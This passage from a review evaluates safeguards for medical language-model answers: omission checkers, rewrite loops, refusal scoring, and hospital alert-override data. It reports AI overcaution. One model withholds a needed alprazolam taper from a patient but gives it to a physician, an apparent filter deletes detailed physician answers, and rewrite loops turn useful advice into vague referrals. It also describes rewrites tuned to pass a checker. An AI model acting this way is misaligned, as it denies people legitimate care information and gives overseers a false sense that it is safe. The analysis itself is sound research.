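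Turning the open question into a series of closed ones helped, while rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did little. In one method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, a second step removes weak items and grades the rest by severity, and a third step looks for each fact in the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt covering the same steps caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost. When the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere, the first method caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four.

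The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an overall score, so it is easy to miss.

The eight original checkers ran without a reasoning budget, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. In a smaller test, adding a budget raised a plain checker's success on omission pairs from 57% to 67%, but detection of added and altered content also rose, so omissions remained harder to detect. Two of the designs showed the same gap when run on a different company's model, although one flagged about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Fox and colleagues use one of the other checkers they tested in their own production system, so they had no obvious interest in finding that it performed close to chance on omissions.

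A checker of consultation notes can get the list of facts that a note should contain from the transcript, but a safeguard for a model's answers to doctors' questions would have to build its list from guidelines and the patient's record. For the woman on warfarin, a checker can determine whether the answer recommends a clotting test, but only if the test is on the list. Clinicians are not a reliable substitute for such a list. In a study of drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and omissions and false statements were about equally hard for them to catch.

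The first method also identifies the missing fact, which a clinician can check in seconds and a reviser could add. The single prompt produces only a score, so clinicians would learn little more from a warning based on it than that the note needs another look.

### A checker that flags too much

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows the opposite fault. Evidence-sufficiency prompting tells a model to list the evidence it has and the evidence it lacks, decide whether it has enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it does not. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 clinical questions both with this prompt and with an ordinary one. Many of the questions lacked information that a doctor would need. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, labeled answers unsafe if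 they gave definite advice on insufficient or contradictory evidence without admitting uncertainty or asking for the missing information.

By these labels, the prompt cut unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. When a second checker, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 percentage points, about half as large. The prompt also lowered correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% on a separate set of cases with complete information, because the models declined to answer much more often. The drop was 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

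Three physicians then reviewed 120 answers without seeing either checker's labels. The first checker had called 44% of them unsafe, while the majority of physicians called 6.7% unsafe. Its positive predictive value was therefore about 15%. In a further set of answers, two physicians considered 46 that the first checker had labeled unsafe and the second safe, and judged all 46 to be safe. (The study excluded a third physician's ratings for that set as unreliable.)

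If a safeguard used the first checker on 1,000 answers like those in the 120-answer review, it would issue about 440 warnings. Physicians would agree with about 66, and the other 374 would be false alarms. A safeguard that revised flagged answers instead would rewrite those 374 acceptable answers. Better models would not solve the problem, because in another test the checker flagged 45% of the answers that physicians considered safe.

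The checker seems to miss very few dangerous answers, but the evidence is thin. Afrasyab estimated its sensitivity from 72 answers chosen to include more dangerous ones, and it flagged all six that most physicians called unsafe (95% confidence interval 61% to 100%). When one physician's objection was enough to count an answer as unsafe, it flagged seven of eight. Claude Sonnet 5 would raise far fewer false alarms, but it had scored only one unsafe answer from this set, too few to estimate how many hazards it would miss.

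### Finding the problem and finding the remedy

The tests so far used stored messages, simulated records or constructed cases. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used the coded records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside in England. The system it tested, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, looked for problems with a patient's current medicines and proposed a remedy. This differs from checking a model's answer, but both tasks require finding medication hazards for a particular patient. An experienced clinician reviewed the results for 277 patients, a sample chosen to include many complicated cases.

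The system flagged all 206 patients who had a problem that needed action, a sensitivity of 100%, and correctly passed 59 of the 71 who did not, a specificity of 83.1%. It did much worse on the details, identifying every problem correctly in 121 of the 206 patients and also getting the remedy fully right in only 71 of those. Including the 59 patients it correctly passed, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277, or 46.9%.

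These figures favor warning over revising. A message asking the clinician to review the patient's medicines would have been justified almost every time it was sent, but carrying out the proposed remedy would have been entirely right for only about a third of the patients who had a real problem.

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five types:

- Overconfidence (51 failures). The system acted where it should have asked for more information, for instance by stopping verapamil, a heart drug, without finding out why the patient was taking it.
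- Rules applied without regard to the patient (49). For a frail woman of 80 who had stopped several heart medicines nine months earlier, it recommended restarting all of them.
- Ignorance of how care works in practice (30). It treated ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as an accidental duplicate, although a dose of 3.75 mg requires both.
- Factual errors (25). It claimed, for example, that a brand of angina medicine contained an opioid.
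- Unsafe ways of reaching a sensible goal (23). It advised stopping amitriptyline at once, when the patient needed a gradual reduction.

Only 14% of the failures were factual, so giving the system a better drug reference would not fix most of them. The reviewers expected that following the advice would have caused no harm or mild harm in about 92% of the failures, and severe harm in one, the verapamil case.

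Fixed rules also had trouble with context. The researchers had used established prescribing-safety rules to pick some of the patients, and in 51 of these 73 cases the clinician agreed that the patient needed action for the reason specified in the rule. For the rule about combining warfarin with an antibiotic, the clinician agreed in 7 of 10 cases.

The perfect sensitivity may be overstated, because the clinician saw the system's output while deciding whether a problem existed. When the researchers reran the system on the same patients, it flagged, on average, more than a third of those it had first passed. From this inconsistency, they calculated that the system's agreement with the clinician should have been at most about 88%, but it was 95.7%. They attribute the difference to anchoring, the influence of an answer the reviewer has already seen.

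Among randomly chosen patients who met none of the prescribing-safety rules, the system flagged 46.3%, and the clinician confirmed about nine in ten of those flags. If a practice turned every flag into an interruptive alert, it would interrupt its doctors for nearly half of these patients. The doctors might stop reading the alerts despite their high positive predictive value.

### From the bench to the clinic

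A checker's results on constructed notes may not carry over to ordinary documents. More than 90% of the complete constructed notes received the top score from Fox and colleagues' single-prompt checker, so the rule was to flag any note that scored lower. The researchers then tried the checker on real notes from commercial products. Only 55.8% of those in which a review panel had found no fault received the top score, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44%. The checker became usable again only after the researchers set a new threshold on real notes, and a hospital would probably have to do the same with its own documents.

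On a test set, a checker also gets equal credit for every hazard it finds, even one the clinician would have noticed unaided. In the Stanford data, for example, 989 of the 1,025 errors that the checker with retrieval reported in 1,570 drafts were in drafts that clinicians had not used. Warnings about those drafts might have saved a little reading time, but they could not have kept the errors out of the replies.

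The remaining 36 reported errors were in drafts that clinicians did use, where a warning might have changed what the patient received. Missed escalations and missing safety instructions made up a slightly larger share of the errors in these drafts than in the discarded ones, as one would expect if clinicians overlook omissions. But the differences were about one percentage point or less, too small to rely on with so few errors. The labels also don't indicate whether a clinician who read and accepted a draft would have changed it after a warning or dismissed the warning along with the false ones.

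## What happens to an answer when a safeguard rewrites or withholds it

A safeguard can send the checker's verdict back to the language model and have it write a new answer before anyone reads the first one. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes this arrangement as a review-and-retry workflow. For the woman on warfarin, it could run as follows:

1. The model drafts an answer that recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.
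2. The checker returns the verdict Unsafe and gives the interaction with warfarin as the reason.
3. The software adds the verdict and the reason to the model's input, and the model writes a new answer, perhaps with nitrofurantoin.
4. The checker examines the new answer. If it passes, the doctor sees it. If it fails, the loop repeats up to a fixed number of attempts, after which the safeguard blocks the answer.

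The worked model assumed a single, unchecked rewrite. In theory, a second check would help a great deal if it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, and if the safeguard blocked any rewrite that the checker flagged again.

| Per 1,000 answers | p = 8% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards accepted, rewrite not checked | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| Hazards accepted, rewrite checked | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Answers blocked | 35 | 20 |

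With a second check, revising would be better than warning even at the lower hazard rate, but it would block some answers, 40 to 48% of which contain no hazard. However, the two checks are unlikely to be independent. The model has rewritten the answer to pass this particular checker, and the checker will probably miss the same things in the second round as in the first. If the checker passed every rewrite, accepted hazards would return to 19.0 and 7.6. More attempts also give a hazard that survives rewriting more chances to get through. With three independent checks at 90% sensitivity, a hazard that no rewrite removes reaches the clinician 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single check.

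### Showing the model what to change

A verdict and a reason may not identify which words in an answer are wrong, so the model may change the wrong part. In one example from the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, an answer recommends a statin for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL and cites a US guideline that excludes patients with levels above 190. The citation is wrong, but the statin may still be right. A model given only an "unsafe" verdict could remove the statin, whereas one given the location of the error can correct the citation and keep the recommendation.

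The MedGuard developers trained a specialist model for this task. It returns the numbers of the faulty sentences and marks an omission with a number between two sentences, so "Sentence 3.5" means that a warning should go between the third and fourth. Software could use these markers to leave every other sentence unchanged and show the doctor a one-line change, although the developers don't describe doing so.

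The final MedGuard model combines the training of several specialist models. One of these specialists, trained to find errors in medical texts, was tested on three sets of texts with at most one error each. It scored a point for recognizing that a text was correct, or for recognizing that a text was faulty and identifying the exact sentence with the error. The largest version of the specialist scored 77.4%, 83.2% and 90.9% on the three sets. Its scores for the verdict alone were at most half a percentage point higher, so when it recognized a faulty text, it almost always found the right sentence. On the first set, the best of ten models without this training scored 53.1%, and the final MedGuard model scored 74.0%.

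Errors may be harder to locate in ordinary advice, which can contain several. The position of errors in these texts may also have made them easier to find. In the annotated training examples, 82.3% of the errors were in the last third of the text, and two of the three test sets come from the same collections. The developers varied the position of errors in their additional training examples to discourage guessing. They did not measure whether answers improved when a model used the error locations to revise them, which is what a safeguard's designer would most want to know.

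### When the safeguard measures its own success

*CareGuardAI* does report results for a complete loop of checking and rewriting, in a system for patients. A small language model first sorts the question into a risk category and gives instructions to the answering model, GPT-4o-mini. Two checkers, both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical safety and the other for hallucination (false or unsupported claims). The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the checkers' criticisms back for a rewrite, for at most three rounds. If the answer still fails, the system refuses and refers the patient to a professional.

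The developers removed one component at a time and ran each version on 200 questions from a test that includes planted false answers.

| Version | Acceptable on both scales | Rewritten | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| No instructions before the draft | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| No hallucination check | 58.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| No safety check | 98.0% | 60.5% | 0.5% |

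The full system rewrote one answer in 200, and at most about seven across the 1,116 questions in the three main test sets. Its high success rate is therefore weak evidence that rewriting works. Most of the effect seems to come from the instructions given before the draft, since without them the system blocked 61% of its answers. That version made no rewrites, so the test doesn't show how many of the blocked answers rewriting could have fixed.

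The version without a safety check is better evidence for rewriting, because it revised 60.5% of its answers and 98% of its final answers were acceptable. But the 60.5% is hard to reconcile with the first row. The full system applies the same hallucination check plus a safety check, so it should rewrite at least as many drafts. It rewrote far fewer, and the paper does not explain why.

The percentages also depend on the checkers that control release, because an answer counts as acceptable when the two Llama-based checkers give it low scores, the same condition that ends the loop. In a separate test, the hallucination checker had an AUROC of 77%, meaning it would rate a false answer as riskier than a true one about 77% of the time. A checker of that quality can't establish that 99.5% of answers are safe. The paper reports no clinicians' ratings of the released answers, which could have provided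 an independent measure.

The published examples suggest that some errors are easier to repair than others. One draft attributed migraines to an invented hormonal pathway. The rewrite replaced it with genetic, environmental and lifestyle factors, so the reader lost nothing useful. In another example, a parent asked what to give a child with a fever of 101, and the draft listed doses of two medicines without knowing the child's weight. The rewrite removed the unsafe doses and said that over-the-counter medicines may help, that their use depends on age and weight, and that the parent should consult a professional. It didn't ask for the child's weight or name a medicine. When the advice itself is unsafe, the loop can pass its checks by making the answer vaguer. The developers acknowledge that the system may refer too many low-risk questions to healthcare providers, adding to costs and clinicians'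 workload.

### When a refusal counts as success

Withdrawn drugs are a natural test for a loop because a model's training data may predate the withdrawal, which a web search can reveal. For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the treatment that best fits the condition is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because of its effects on the heart.

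A single language model performs every step of their loop, with different instructions for each. It chooses a treatment, extracts the drug and the condition from its own answer, and searches the web for regulatory action against that drug. If it finds any, it adds the drug to a banned list and chooses again, up to three times. If no acceptable option remains, it refuses to recommend anything.

Without the loop, the five open-weight models tested gave what the paper counts as hallucinated recommendations on 90 to 99% of the questions. With the loop, the rate was 36 to 41%, a fall of 53 to 63 percentage points. The models still chose the withdrawn or restricted drug on 26 to 34% of questions. Technical failures may explain part of this, since 14 to 26% of calls to the loop's components returned no usable result.

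The published figures fit a scoring rule that gives zero for every refusal and deducts a quarter of a point for every definite recommendation. Under this rule, a model that switched from a withdrawn drug to a suitable alternative would lose as much as one that kept the withdrawn drug, and a program that refused all 103 questions would get the best possible score. No question had a safe drug as its correct answer, so the test could not measure how often the loop blocks good advice. This matters in practice for drugs with boxed warnings, because doctors prescribe many of them, including warfarin, every day.

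The study gives a reason to separate searching for evidence from deciding what to do with it. In a few trials with commercial chatbots that could browse the web, Osama and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 recommended a drug even though its answer stated that the drug had been withdrawn. Ghafouri's checkers made a similar mistake when they noted a contradiction but passed the case. A program that removes listed drugs from the options would not depend on the model to act on the evidence it found.

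### Review by a second model

A fairer test of revision needs answers that can be wrong in either direction and a standard that does not come from the safeguard. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test, built from questions that clinicians had sent to specialists. Reiter's figures on omissions come from this study, which the researchers have since revised and enlarged.

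The test cases came from a pool of 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician asks a specialist for written advice about a patient. Physicians picked candidate cases and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients, and specialists approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. The specialists also chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the medical history, which produced another 1,000 versions. All the tested models did worse on these versions.

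To define harm, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case, then condensed the 17,278 proposals to 4,249. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less counted as an error of commission. A score of 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a score of 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. In a simplified example about a urinary infection, the good actions include a urine test and a first-line antibiotic, and the bad ones include opioids for the pain.

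A language model then compared each answer with the rated actions. It agreed with three physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

Depending on the model, answers had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers also calculated that taking no action had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they evaluated. This suggests that withholding answers can be harmful, but the comparison is extreme because a doctor who gets no answer will usually still do something for the patient.

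Wu and colleagues tested three ways of adding review. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a serial chain, a second model revises the first model's answer. In a parallel ensemble, several models answer separately and another combines their answers. Across various combinations of three leading models, review did not always improve on the best single model. The gains depended on a strong model coming last, and a poor choice or order of models could make answers worse. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work.

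This is better evidence for revision than the results from systems that score themselves, because physicians set the standard. Since most severe errors were omissions, a useful reviewer probably helps largely by adding missing actions. A safeguard that mostly deletes or softens statements would not provide that benefit. These reviewers also worked on every answer, not just those flagged by a checker, so they could change sound answers too. Masimov and colleagues' finding that corrections can introduce a large share of the remaining errors therefore applies fully to this design.

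### What physicians did with good advice

A complete answer helps the patient only if the physician uses it. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians who did not specialize in the relevant fields. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the cases, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources without AI, a chat window with GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. The researchers scored the plans against the same list of rated actions.

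Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. The difference was larger when the researchers compared physicians who had used AI with those who had not, but that comparison was not randomized because physicians chose whether to use it. The gains were modest, and assisted physicians still scored below leading models alone.

The chat records show that physicians who used the assistant exchanged messages with it 1.8 times per case on average. They lost some of the benefit because their plans left out many of its recommendations that experts considered correct. If they had included every recommendation, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the assistant's advice alone, so the physicians also contributed useful content that the assistant's advice lacked.

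Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a physician might do without including them in a written plan. Even so, the result matters for a safeguard that repairs omissions, because a doctor may pass over a needed clotting test added as the ninth item in a list, just as she might pass over a warning.

### What withholding costs

Blocking an answer can cause harm by omission, which is easy to miss because a refusal contains no bad advice. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) therefore scored harmful statements and harmful omissions separately. In 54 of its 60 medical scenarios, the clinically correct response was likely to conflict with a model's safety training. The other six were controls in which caution was correct. Six models answered each scenario ten times. The omission scale ran from 0, for an answer that gives the person a workable plan, to 4, for a total refusal.

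In one scenario, a patient takes 6 mg a day of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures when stopped abruptly. Her psychiatrist has retired, she has ten days of pills left, and the next appointment is six weeks away. In all ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give her a schedule for reducing the dose. When someone writing as a psychiatrist gave the same facts, it provided a substantive plan all ten times.

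Gringras repeated this comparison with 22 pairs of questions. GPT-5.2 needed separate treatment, but the other five models all withheld more from patients than from physicians, with an average difference of 0.38 points on the omission scale. The difference came almost entirely from actions that were likely to conflict with safety training. Answers to physicians included 82.0% of these actions, compared with 68.9% for patients. For other actions, the rates were 72.9% for physicians and 71.2% for patients. Opus 4.6 did the main scoring, using a protocol written by Gringras, who is a physician. When he removed Opus as both scorer and subject, the average difference fell to 0.27 points but remained statistically significant.

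These five models withhold information themselves, mainly from patients, so their behavior is weak evidence about a separate safeguard for clinicians. GPT-5.2 is more relevant. According to Gringras, a filter that acts after the model has written its answer removed 33.2% of its responses to physicians and none of its responses to patients. The filter removed nine of ten answers to a physician's question about rationing insulin, and the remaining answer was excellent. For alprazolam, it removed eight of ten. It removed none in the four of 22 pairs where the physician's question called for few drug names or doses. He concludes that the filter reacts to dense pharmacological language and so treats detailed advice as dangerous.

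This would be a serious fault in a tool for doctors, since the most useful answers would be the most likely to disappear. But the filter is inferred from the pattern of missing answers, and OpenAI is not reported to have confirmed it. The test also limited each output to 2,048 tokens, or fragments of words. If hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, the model could use it up on a complex question before producing any visible text, which would leave a similar pattern of missing answers. Repeating the physicians' questions with a higher limit would help to tell the two explanations apart.

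Gringras chose the scenarios to provoke conflict, so the rates do not measure how often models withhold advice in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The control scenarios also show that some answers should be cautious, for example when someone asks for an exact insulin dose without giving the information needed to calculate it.

In the study, an ordinary language-model judge found no omission harm in 81.5% of the responses where the main scoring had found some. If a safeguard loop used such a judge to check its rewrites, a rewrite that deleted a necessary dose schedule would look like an improvement, and the loop would stop there. A loop therefore needs a separate test for missing advice, such as Fox and colleagues' list of required facts, or it will tend to turn difficult answers into refusals.

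### Acting before the answer is written

A safeguard can also instruct the model before it writes anything. The first component of *CareGuardAI*, for example, looks for signs of special risk, such as pregnancy, and can ask the patient multiple-choice questions about missing facts. It then adds fixed instructions for the type of question the patient asked, such as an order not to prescribe.

On 466 patient questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, these instructions cut the share of answers with unsafe advice from 19.7% to 2.8%. Violations fell from 57.7% to 11.3% for questions that asked for a prescription, and from 30.3% to zero for those that invited an overconfident diagnosis. On the same questions, the full system then rewrote only about one answer. By the developers' measures, instructions given in advance accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe advice, and they avoided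 the delay of a second draft.

Safeguard instructions can also keep a model from writing useful content, so nobody sees what is missing. A patient who was six months pregnant asked whether she could take aspirin. Without the instructions, GPT-4o-mini replied that she should consult her healthcare provider. It added that doctors may recommend a low dose for women at risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous complication with high blood pressure), but that regular or high doses are generally inadvisable. With an instruction not to prescribe, it replied only that aspirin has uses and risks and that she should ask her obstetrician or midwife. The developers classed the first answer as an unsafe prescription, but the guidelines they cite recommend aspirin for some high-risk women, and the first answer was closer to that advice.

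For a clinician's tool, the screening questions may be more useful than the prohibitions. If the software asked which medicines the woman with the urinary infection was taking, the model could consider warfarin in its first draft. A rewrite cannot add a fact that neither the model nor the checker has. But each question takes some of the doctor's time, and too many questions would create the same problem as too many alerts. *CareGuardAI* skips questions when the patient has already given the information.

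Instructions can also be written to make answers more complete rather than more cautious. Wu and colleagues gave models an example that encouraged a full set of recommendations, which improved the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of specialized clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The researchers suggest that the specialized tools already had carefully written instructions. An instruction that reduces one model's omissions may therefore make another model worse, so a hospital that changes its model would have to test the instruction again.

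## What hospital records show about overridden alerts

A warning helps only if the clinician responds to it. For more than twenty years, hospital computers have logged how clinicians respond to warnings, almost all of them rule-based alerts about prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The Boston physician David Bates co-wrote 16 of the 23 studies, so much of the evidence probably comes from a small group of hospitals.

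Where researchers have followed the same hospitals over time, override rates have tended to rise. Légat and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, clinicians at two academic medical centers overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. In the other, which was smaller, the rate rose from 68.6% to 81.2% between 2001 and 2006. Recent rates at other hospitals are higher. Physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (92%) in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2023). Clinicians at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, 2026).

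The response also depends on how hard an alert is to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Reminders stopped 0.99% of the 52,146 prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2% of 68,341, and mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of 3,427. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the difficulty of overriding them may not be the only reason for the differences. Prescribers had almost no choice about following mandatory alerts, so the 96.9% figure is also little evidence of whether they agreed with them.

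### Whether the overrides were right

To find out whether an override was justified, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart and apply criteria agreed in advance. Results vary widely across the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list, even for a single type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
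| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |

The 0% comes from a study limited to overrides for which the clinician had selected "inaccurate warning" as the reason. Even without that study, the range for drug interactions is wide, and differences in prescribing probably explain only part of it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. In a study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, Nanji and colleagues reported that 12% of overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. The two studies shared several authors, and clinicians overrode about 60%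 of interaction alerts in both.

Such a gap seems more likely to come from the choice of cases or the reviewers' criteria. Reviewers within each study agreed closely (kappas of 0.84 and 0.89), but this shows only that they applied their criteria consistently. *The most commonly overridden CDS alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Nanji and colleagues' reviewers judged 53% of 600 overrides appropriate across all types of alert. Alanazi and colleagues cite a later study of hospital inpatients by Nanji's group, in which the figure was about 60%.

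An intensive-care study by Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), which Poly and colleagues also include, shows how poorly an override rate measures danger.

| Type of alert | Clinicians overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides | Adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |
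| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |

Clinicians accepted nearly every alert about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but most of their few overrides were wrong. They overrode nearly every kidney alert and were usually right. An earlier study at the same hospital found a lower override rate for kidney alerts, 74.4%, but reviewers approved only 27% of those overrides. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own software, which had carefully tailored kidney alerts, with a commercial system. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The override rate probably rose because the alerts had become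 less useful, not because clinicians had become more careless.

### Harm after an override

Across all five types of alert in the intensive-care study, 16.5 adverse drug events occurred per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Patients whose alerts were inappropriately overridden also spent 2.25 more days in intensive care. Four other studies in the review also found more adverse events after inappropriate overrides. In one of these, which examined dose alerts, the rates were 5.0 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

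This is the best evidence that some ignored alerts matter, but it doesn't show how much harm a better response would have prevented. In the intensive-care study, 52 of the 56 events could have had a cause other than the drug. Very sick patients may also be both harder to prescribe for and more likely to have an adverse event, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. Some rates by alert type, particularly those for dose and for older patients, come from very few cases.

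Most inappropriate overrides led to no detected harm. The hospital's earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts identified seven adverse drug events, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported patient outcomes for allergy alerts, and adverse events after overrides were infrequent in that study too.

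An accepted alert isn't necessarily a success either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 medication alerts, 200 that physicians had overridden and 182 that they had not. Reviewers considered only 28 clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 that physicians did not override, the other 154 were irrelevant, and some of these may have led physicians to change a good order. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts were often overridden, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher in the system as a whole. But a hospital that aimed only to raise acceptance could cause more of these unnecessary changes.

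### What the log records

Many systems prompt clinicians for a reason when they override an alert. At the Saudi hospital, physicians most often selected "will monitor as recommended" (33.0%), "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%) or a statement that the patient had already tolerated the combination (25.7%). They selected no reason for 13.0% of overrides. Alanazi and colleagues interpret the answers as a sign that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of most of the interactions. But the study did not measure patient outcomes, and a menu choice is weak evidence that anyone then monitored the patient.

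The logged reason for an override is also weak evidence that the physician read the alert. Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that false alerts were so frequent that they often knew when one was coming and chose a meaningless reason, such as the default. The log entry looks the same whether the physician considered the message carefully or clicked from habit. Some systems also record how long the alert stayed open, which can rule out careful reading if the time was very short. A long time may only mean that the physician was interrupted.

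Suppose the doctor of the woman on warfarin keeps the antibiotic but, because of the alert, orders a clotting test she would otherwise have forgotten. The log counts this as an override, although the alert did what its designers wanted, so a high override rate can hide useful changes in care. The log also has no entry for an interaction the software missed, so a system can have a low override rate and still fail to warn about many hazards.

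### Allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already taken

Hospital records are unusually useful for finding false positives among allergy alerts, because they show which drugs a patient has already received. Masud and colleagues compared each of the 101,492 alerts with the patient's recorded allergies and earlier doses. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the allergy record. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% the hospital had given it after the allergy was recorded.

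Masud and colleagues suggest that software could suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. The 9,111 patients in the study averaged 11 alerts each, so this would remove many interruptions. But an earlier dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug. The study counted doses without checking for reactions afterward, and some patients presumably received the drug only because a clinician had overridden an earlier alert. If that override was a mistake, the software would still count the dose as evidence of safety. Patients later received the same drug again in 56% of cases, which suggests that many of them did tolerate it, but checking the notes for reactions would provide better evidence.

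These differences hardly affected how clinicians responded. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no such record. For recorded reactions that could be life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, they overrode 98.5%, compared with 98.9% for milder ones. If clinicians had been weighing each alert, we would expect them to have accepted noticeably more of those about a dangerous reaction to an untried drug. Perhaps even these alerts were nearly all false, because so many concerned a related drug. More worryingly, clinicians may have stopped distinguishing one alert from another.

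### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

The two accounts of alert fatigue, overload from too many messages and desensitization to a familiar one, call for different remedies. A hospital would remove useless alerts to reduce overload, but retire or redesign old alerts to counter desensitization.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, tested both accounts in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers tested for overload by checking whether clinicians accepted fewer alerts if they had more patients or visits, sicker patients, more alerts per visit, or more repeats. About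 a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them about the same patient that year.

Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept reminders. But the acceptance rate fell, in relative terms, by 30% for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%), and by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats (5% to 14%). The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders, so one more per visit would correspond to a rate of about 14%. The pattern for repeated drug alerts was similar but less certain, since clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts and the rate could hardly fall further.

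To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month each first appeared. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65. The researchers think the decline came from patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts prompting clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitization could explain that fall, but clinicians may also have run out of suitable patients.

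The evidence for overload also has weaknesses. The study compared clinicians' average rates, so it can't show that a particular doctor pays less attention on a day with more alerts. Accepting few reminders may also cause clinicians to see more repeats, rather than the reverse, because an ignored reminder is likely to return at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who had overridden the first instance of a drug alert overrode the next one 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those who had accepted the first. These figures don't show whether the clinicians who kept overriding were irritated by the repetition or still had the same good reason.

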